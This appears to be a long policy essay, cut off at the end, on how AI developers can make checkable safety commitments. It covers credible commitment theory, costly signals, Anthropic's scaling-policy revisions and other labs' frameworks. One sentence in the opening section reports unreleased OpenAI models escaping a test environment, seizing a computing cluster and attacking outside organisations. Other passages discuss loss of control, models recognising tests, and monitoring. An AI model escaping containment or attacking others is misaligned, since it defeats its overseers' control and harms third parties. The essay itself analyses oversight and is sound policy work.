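# How an AI developer can show credible commitment to existential safety without calling for a pause

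## What makes a safety promise credible

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. Existential safety is the work of preventing either outcome. Much of that work falls to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose AI models are among the most capable. Leaders and employees of these companies say publicly that the danger is real while they continue to build AI.

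Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress think tank, described in 2026 how the danger might arise. One possibility is that an attacker uses AI to help create a virus and releases it before anyone can develop or distribute a defence. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and they beat human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. Another possibility is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. A mild case occurred in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

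Recursive self-improvement, using AI to build better AI that then speeds up the next round, would make both routes more dangerous. Capabilities would arrive sooner than the defences against them, and people would oversee less of the work. Fist and Khan concede that the existing evidence makes these risks hard to evaluate, but they consider the risks plausible enough to prepare for.

### Why a developer's word is weak evidence

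A company that promises to handle this danger carefully may well mean it, but outsiders have trouble telling because the company knows much more than they do. Developers appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, according to Fist and Khan, so the most capable model in existence is usually one the public has never used. Outsiders also rely on the companies to report much of the bad news. OpenAI disclosed the July break-out itself, and outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies have not disclosed.

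AI companies also have financial reasons to move fast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to a call for slower progress from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market. Even supposing that Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf objects to an industry with these incentives policing itself. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of slower progress, raises a similar concern about the two leading companies, which have debts to pay off and valuations to justify.

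Competition can also undermine a safety promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both slow down. A company that presses on can take the market if its rival slows, and avoids losing badly if its rival presses on too. Each therefore does better by pressing on whatever its rival does, so both race through a danger they would rather approach slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition acknowledging that no lab could step back alone under "intense competitive pressure". A company in that position can make a safety promise in good faith and still break it when a competitor pulls ahead.

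### Pausing and pacing

The petition's title refers to pacing, which people easily confuse with a pause. A pause halts the training of more capable models, while pacing only slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles per hour to 10,000. Some proposals cover both. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). This call did not commit Anthropic to any pause of its own.

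The best-known case for pacing is Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI's growing role in building its own successors helped persuade him, as did the July break-out, which he thought a more capable group of agents could have turned into a catastrophe. He saw little sense in the calls for a pause that began in 2023, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could neither act coherently nor deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, meaning how well an AI system's aims match what its developers intend, was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in the models of 2026, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

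Amodei was blunter about a halt in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last point. His position rests on a strategy he calls the race to the top. A company adopts a careful practice, its new recruits tell the employers they turned down that the practice decided their choice, and those employers adopt it too. Other companies are under the most pressure to follow when the careful company leads the field, but Amodei admits that leading also speeds the field up.

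Opponents think that slowing AI development is not nearly enough. The strictest, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the campaign group PauseAI, hold that nobody should build superhuman AI until someone knows how to make it safe. Lifland (2026) comes close to this position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

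Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is much shorter, so if only American companies slowed down, they would use up that lead before the safety work was finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei asserts, but never really argues, that careful work can make the risks very small. On this view, a company that races to the top is still racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and draws others into the race.

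The choice between the plans therefore depends mainly on how long alignment will take. If it needs only another year or two of work, Amodei's plan may leave enough time for it before the American lead runs out. If it needs ten years, the lead is too short, and no single company's promise could change that. Nobody has a measurement that settles this. Either plan, though, depends on people believing what developers say about their own conduct, because a halt that nobody can check reassures a rival no more than an unchecked promise to be careful.

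### Binding oneself

A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders have reason to believe because they can check it and because breaking it would hurt whoever made it. The idea owes a great deal to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that the limit is $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes $16,000 his real limit, and the seller can confirm this by seeing the bet.

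Schelling noticed a weakness in the buyer's bet with a third party. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. A commitment therefore holds only as long as whoever can cancel it refuses to. A company that writes its own safety policy and can rewrite it at will can release itself without anyone else's agreement.

The house buyer uses commitment to gain at someone else's expense, but a developer that wants to reassure people is making what Schelling calls a promise. Parties need promises whenever an agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat. One of the essay's small games has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, and its players get the outcome they both prefer only if they trust each other or make enforceable promises. Schelling's business example is the corporation's "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that couldn't be would struggle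 to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could enforce its promises.

Reputation can help hold a company to its promises where the law does not, if the public learns both what the company promised and what it then did. This is hard when the promise is vague. In 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid to Europe announced that it would adjust countries' allotments to reward sound policies and penalise countries without them. It had not set the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had raised or lowered an allotment, and Schelling reports that the plan "suffered from implausibility". A developer's pledge to spend more on safety has the same problem if it gives no starting figure.

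When nobody can observe the conduct itself, the parties have to base the bargain on something they can observe, as when an employer treats a specified loss of stock as evidence of theft. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled in 1993 that ancient enemies gave each other hostages and even exchanged spies so that authentic information could pass between them. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, serve much the same purpose.

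### Costly signals

A company that binds itself changes what it will want to do later, while a signal gives evidence of what kind of company it already is. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can identify productive workers when they cannot observe productivity before hiring. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

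A less productive worker who gets the education is left with 2 − *y\**, compared with 1 without it, and so skips it whenever *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − *y\**/2, and gets the education whenever *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even though education doesn't raise productivity in this example. The sorting comes entirely from the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Raising *y\** within this range leaves the more productive workers worse off without improving the sorting, so a signal can cost more than it needs to.

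For AI companies, then, a costly signal is an action that a careless company would lose too much by imitating. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that being believed is worth 5 to a developer. Opening the company to auditors costs a careful developer 2, in staff time and minor embarrassment, and a careless one 8, because it must fix or explain what the auditors find. Now suppose the company obtains redaction rights, a contractual power to remove information from the auditors' public report, and that these cut the careless developer's cost to 4.

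| Net gain from opening up (illustrative) | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors publish freely | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Company holds redaction rights | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

In the top row, only the careful developer lets the auditors in, so outsiders can rightly infer that it is careful. In the bottom row, both developers let them in, so outsiders can't use access to tell the two apart. Outsiders who realize this will stop giving credit for audits, leaving the careful developer with no way to stand out. A larger reward for being believed has the same effect. If being believed were worth 9, for example because a government contract depended on it, the careless developer would let in even auditors who publish freely.

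Real sacrifices are harder to interpret. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced it to act. A forced sacrifice is poor evidence of character, since a careless company would have had to make it too.

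### From theory to AI companies

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, examines how AI developers can make claims about their systems that others can verify. Under its definition, a developer earns trust by providing evidence for its claims and is trustworthy if it routinely provides enough, regardless of its intentions. The report covers fairness and privacy as well as safety and security, so a developer could meet its standard on many points that have no bearing on extinction. It also acknowledges that verifiable claims are not enough on their own, and that laws and their enforcement matter a great deal.

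*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies signalling theory to AI using four mechanisms from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, and would suffer for breaking it. It sinks costs when it spends money at the start, for instance on large testing facilities. Installment costs recur in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs come at the start, but the company can earn them back through its later conduct, as with some investments in interpretable models. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. That definition fits tying hands much better than sinking costs, because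 a company bears sunk costs whether or not it keeps its word.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and installment costs are weak evidence of restraint, because a state that plans to cheat later for an enormous prize would willingly accept them now. Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain, and reputational damage is probably too small a penalty. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. One example is escrow, where the state deposits assets that it recovers if it keeps its word and forfeits if it doesn't, though the deposit might have to be implausibly large.

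The paper gives two reasons a promise may not be credible. Under the "power shift" problem, powerful AI may make an actor so much richer and stronger that penalties that would hurt it today become trivial. Under the "type shift" problem, an actor's intentions change, because new people take over or because power changes the people already there. The paper is about states, and companies differ in one helpful way, which is that they are subject to courts and governments. Both problems still seem to apply to companies. A fine that would hurt a developer this year may be negligible once its models do most of its research, and a chief executive who makes a sincere promise can lose the job.

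### Five tests for a promise

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies have committed to, asks them to distinguish their plans from binding commitments, and to demonstrate their good actions as well as announce them. The theory suggests five tests for a promise. It should be specific enough that two fair-minded people would agree on whether the company had broken it. Outsiders should be able to observe whether the company keeps it. Breaking it should have consequences that matter to the company. The company should find it hard to change the promise alone. Finally, the promise should be relevant to existential risk, since a developer can keep many strict promises about less important things. The examples below are invented.

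| Test | A promise that passes | A promise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "We will run these twelve tests on every new model before our staff use it." | "We will test our models thoroughly." |
| Observable by outsiders | "An outside assessor will publish the date and result of each test." | "Our safety team will review the results in confidence." |
| Costly to break | "If we skip a test, we lose the $1 billion we have put in escrow." | "If we skip a test, we will reflect on the reasons." |
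| Hard for the company to change alone | "An outside body can veto any change to this rule." | "We may update this policy from time to time." |
| Relevant to existential risk | "No model will work on AI research until outsiders have tested whether it resists shutdown." | "We will label every image that our models generate." |

Much of what the companies' leaders say fails the first test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Altman's colleague Jakub Pachocki, who expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns across the industry. These are forecasts, and OpenAI could ignore both without breaking its word. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in safe development is a real and highly relevant promise. But it depends on the company's own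 belief, which outsiders cannot observe and the company can revise by itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research is far more specific, though Lifland notes that the company has adopted it as an experiment.

The tests can also conflict. Schelling advises writing a bargain around something observable, but the observable thing may not be what anyone cares about. Outsiders might be able to count the chips in a data centre, for example, while the danger lies in what the models running there can do. A promise that a company cannot change alone may also become outdated, because last year's tests can miss this year's abilities. AI Lab Watch partly answers this by noting that companies can commit now to particular responses to warning signs they specify in advance, even while people disagree about how likely those signs are.

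## Writing a scaling policy that outsiders can check

AI companies usually use a scaling policy to set out how they will respond to warning signs. A scaling policy is a set of published rules that ties safeguards to what a model can do. It consists mainly of if-then commitments, which require the company to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The format suits a developer that doesn't want to pause, because the developer accepts no new restriction until a model shows the ability in question. But outsiders need a way to tell when that has happened.

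### The parts of an if-then commitment

A complete if-then commitment has five parts. The threshold is the level of ability at which the commitment applies, and the measurement is the test of whether a model has reached it. The safeguard is the protection the company must then have in place. The consequence is what the company must stop doing until the safeguard works, and the deadline is when the company must run the test and report the result. If any part is missing, the company can usually comply with the commitment's wording and still do what it wants.

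A company might pledge, "We will not let our models help terrorists make biological weapons." Nobody could show that the company had broken this pledge until after an attack, and perhaps not even then. The table adds the missing parts one at a time. The threshold resembles one in Anthropic's current policy, but the pledge and the numbers are invented.

| Part added | Wording | What the company could still do |
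|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "This rule covers any model that can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon." | Decide for itself what help is significant |
| Measurement | "Sixty science graduates will attempt harmless stand-in tasks, half of them with the model. If that half completes 50% more steps, or the result is unclear, the rule applies." | Respond with a token filter |
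| Safeguard | "The model must have filters that a paid outside team cannot defeat in 500 hours." | Release the model while it works on the filters |
| Consequence | "Until the filters pass, only the staff testing them may use the model." | Put off the trial until after release |
| Deadline | "We will run the trial before anyone else uses the model, and publish the result within 30 days." | Rewrite the policy |

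The words "or the result is unclear" matter because tests may not settle how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026), explaining the latest rewrite of its policy, reported that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Those tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic chose to apply the stricter safeguards anyway. If a policy has no rule for unclear results, the company has to make that choice each time, under whatever commercial pressure it then faces.

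Exact numbers also expose small failures. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic's version history (2026) records the company's view that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair. Nobody could have identified a three-day lapse if the policy had promised only "regular" testing. Anthropic responded by extending the limit to six months so that its staff would not have to rush the tests.

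In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, accepted the outline of an if-then policy at an international summit in Seoul. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, defining thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and tests, so a signatory could meet the commitments with a framework that outsiders could not check.

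### How Anthropic's pause promise disappeared

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set stricter safeguards for more capable models, but left the higher levels largely blank for the time being. In terms anyone could understand, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the relevant level (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). The one narrow exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

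Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but loosened related rules. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often, and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also widened the exception, so that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the United States government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

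Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and put ASL-3 into effect the same month. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. That may well be right, but outsiders saw a company relax a requirement just as it was due to take effect, and they could not easily tell whether the technical reason was sound or merely convenient.

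Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pause promise. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but turned a stricter security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, into a recommendation for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had none, and now starts with weaker ones that it strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic can now go ahead without the safeguards the old rules required by explaining its reasons in a report, where before it had to invoke an exception.

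Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times between April and July. One revision clarified that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that, so the clarification adds no commitment. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### Recommendations, a roadmap and Risk Reports

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with recommendations to the industry, a roadmap of public goals and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the recommendations in a table beside the company's own plans for each capability threshold. The two differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should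 also cover malicious insiders, with controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive.

Anthropic's own plans at that threshold are more modest. It will complete ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, assess its models' alignment, and report what it finds. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Readers can at least see how far the company's plans fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

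Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress on them and does not treat them as hard commitments. Some are quite specific. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. It reported success in October. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons. Anthropic's automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty took weeks or months. This is detailed enough for outsiders to know exactly what Anthropic claims, but they have only its word for the result.

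Other goals were easy to change. On 5 May, Anthropic postponed a study of extremely secure computing environments from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the resources for a broader security project. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 19 October the company retired an alignment goal that had been due on 1 October. It had met much of the goal, but had challenged its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document describing how its models should behave, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Each decision may have been sensible, and Anthropic published them all. But after the alignment goal was retired, the Roadmap had no dated goal under alignment, the heading closest to the danger of losing control.

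Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Each one must describe the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify that risk, which safeguards have changed since the last report and which Roadmap goals it missed. The reports cover released models and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic can redact the public version but must disclose that it has done so. In some circumstances, outsiders review the full text.

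According to the contents list of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misalignment makes numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger, recounts that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed earlier.

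Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's risk reports would be worth much until reading this one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Admitting an embarrassing failure is modest evidence that a company cares about safety, because one that cared only about looking safe would have left it out. However, Mowshowitz's approval assumes that Anthropic has not left out the worst of it without saying so.

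### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by pointing to a collective-action problem much like the prisoner's dilemma. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, but governments had moved slowly, and the ambiguous test results gave it only a weak case for urging them on. Some of the safeguards it had in mind were also more than any single company could put in place. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

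Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the old design was itself a mistake. A company cannot foresee which promises will still make sense in two years, so a rigid promise may force it to do something that no longer helps. He also argues that the pause promise distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the business, the staff who assess the model are under great pressure to conclude that it hasn't. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and hopes a company will describe its risks more honestly when honesty does it less harm.

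Mowshowitz replies that people relied on the old promises. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company whom the post quotes at length, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, publicly rebuked someone who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. The policy had always allowed revisions, but Anthropic benefited because people thought it was firmer than that. Mowshowitz doesn't think that the company should pause just because it once said it would, and he gives it credit for announcing the change in advance. But he thinks that people should trust it less for breaking its promise, and should doubt its new promises too. A follow-up post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), objects that Anthropic has promised to make a good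 argument for safety while keeping the right to decide what counts as one.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. They also value the new information about internal models. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They think it could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's safety goals.

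The collective-action argument supports a promise with an exception for reckless rivals, and Anthropic had already made one. Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is therefore the better reason for the change. But that problem comes from letting the company assess itself, so Anthropic could have kept the consequence instead of removing it and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

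### "Double the rate of progress"

The capability threshold for AI research bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has redefined it repeatedly. The company introduced it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one when it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

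On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower line, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower line and the duty attached to it in version 3.0 of its policy.

The only remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, 2026). Some readers took this to include a doubling of researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that it meant the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic wants to detect the onset of runaway self-improvement, so version 3.4 excluded cases where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other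 obstacles grow and the overall pace stays the same. Both clarifications are reasonable, and they exclude situations that a reader of version 3.0 might have counted.

The policy's own example shows how demanding it is to double the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much compute as the year before, and that better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. The combined gain is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Over two normal years, the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, whereas doubling the year's gain would give only 18-fold. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

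Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubled pace of progress, compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Hardly anyone outside the company could check this, because the data are private and the pace research would have had without AI can only be estimated.

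Even people with the private data found it hard to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic reported that it had not, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted report and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's figures. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of roughly 76-fold in a year, against the 81-fold required. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

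Anthropic then announced on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. As Zinner explains, both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about where the research is heading. Relying on expectations also has an advantage, because by the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened.

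A forecast is harder to check than a test. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not discuss them because of Anthropic's redactions.

The threshold also had no deadline for its safeguards. One of the main measures planned for it was a set of central records of Anthropic's AI development, which the company aimed to have by 1 January 2027, seven weeks after the announcement. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Some of its duties, including outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross this threshold. Anthropic announced that its expected rate of progress had crossed the threshold but named no model that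 had, so it is unclear whether those duties have begun.

Anthropic openly acknowledged crossing its most important line, as Karnofsky hoped a company would do once the admission no longer forced it to stop. The critics can also find support here, because an admission that didn't force Anthropic to stop is weak evidence that it would accept a serious loss for the sake of safety.

### How other developers' frameworks compare

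OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The table compares what each developer would do about AI that speeds up AI research, and whether its promises depend on what rivals do.

| Framework | Threshold for AI research | Response | Dependence on rivals |
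|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Twice the normal rate of progress, or AI that could replace the research staff | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work, with published reports | Stronger measures are recommendations for the industry |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": like giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
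| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI that speeds progress substantially beyond historical rates, or that could fully automate a Google AI research team | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025) | Uncontrolled AI research is one of several risks that the laboratory assesses | Yellow zone: stronger safeguards and limited deployment. Red zone: suspend development or deployment | The zone depends on the model's own risk |

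OpenAI's framework still contains the kind of commitment to halt that Anthropic dropped, but its trigger is much further away, at five times the 2024 pace compared with Anthropic's doubling. A company gives up little by promising to halt at a point it doesn't expect to reach soon, so the strength of the commitment depends on both the threshold and the consequence. OpenAI does seem to take its thresholds seriously in some cases. According to Axios, it was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities.

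OpenAI's exception for rivals is also stricter than Google's. Before lowering a requirement, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google has no comparable procedure, and in 2025 it was already presenting some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, so Anthropic's 2026 rewrite moved it closer to Google's existing position. The Shanghai laboratory's red zone is the plainest rule of the four, but the framework is meant as guidance for AI developers generally, and the rule's force depends on who decides that a model is in the red zone.

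### Drafting choices that bind, and their cost

A company could fix its tests before it trains a model and apply any change only to later models, so that it couldn't revise a test after seeing an unwelcome result. But a fixed test may miss an ability nobody expected, which is one reason Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in 2024. A less rigid rule would let staff add new tests at any time but require them to keep running the old ones and publish both sets of results. This rule would take more staff time and give less protection against tests that every new model passes.

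A scaling policy needs a default for unclear test results. The stricter choice is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the company can show that it hasn't been. Anthropic did this voluntarily for biological weapons, so the approach is workable, but a developer that adopts it will sometimes restrict a harmless model for months while gathering evidence. Letting an outside assessor decide would reduce the temptation to see every unclear result as reassuring, though the company would lose control over part of its release schedule and have to share information it would rather keep private.

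The consequence should be severe enough to matter and small enough for the company to carry out. A promise to halt all development would be so damaging to the company that people may reasonably expect it to break the promise. A narrower rule might forbid staff from using a new model for AI research until the monitoring system is running. That would still slow the company down, which could be painful if a rival had no such rule, but the company could end the restriction by finishing the monitoring system. This answers part of Karnofsky's objection while keeping a consequence in place. The policy would still need a stronger response to dangers that monitoring cannot contain.

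A policy could also limit its exception for reckless rivals by requiring the company to identify the rival's conduct, publish its evidence, and let the exception lapse after, say, 90 days unless the company renews it publicly. These requirements would slow the company's response in a real emergency, and might prevent it from using the exception at all when its evidence was secret. Where a company relies on forecasts, it could publish each one with a date and a range, so that outsiders could later compare it with what happened. This would reveal something about the company's plans to competitors.

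Finally, a policy could guarantee resources as well as results. A company could promise to keep a given number of researchers working on alignment, as Williams and Freund suggest for the Roadmap, even though it can't promise to solve alignment by a set date. Outsiders could check such a promise much more easily than a claim of scientific progress. The promise would also make it harder for the company to move people when priorities change, as Anthropic did in May, or to wind down work that has stopped finding anything, such as Anthropic's routine check of training data.

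## Testing models with outsiders before release

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, an outside assessor needs to test the model or at least check the company's own tests. Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, all want outsiders to examine frontier models before the public can use them.

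The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, expects outside assessments to confirm companies' claims, bring independent methods and add expertise. Confirmation matters most to people deciding whether to trust a company. A test can confirm a claim only if the model could have failed and the public would have heard about the failure. Both conditions depend on the developer's choices, starting with who does the testing.

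### Choosing the tester

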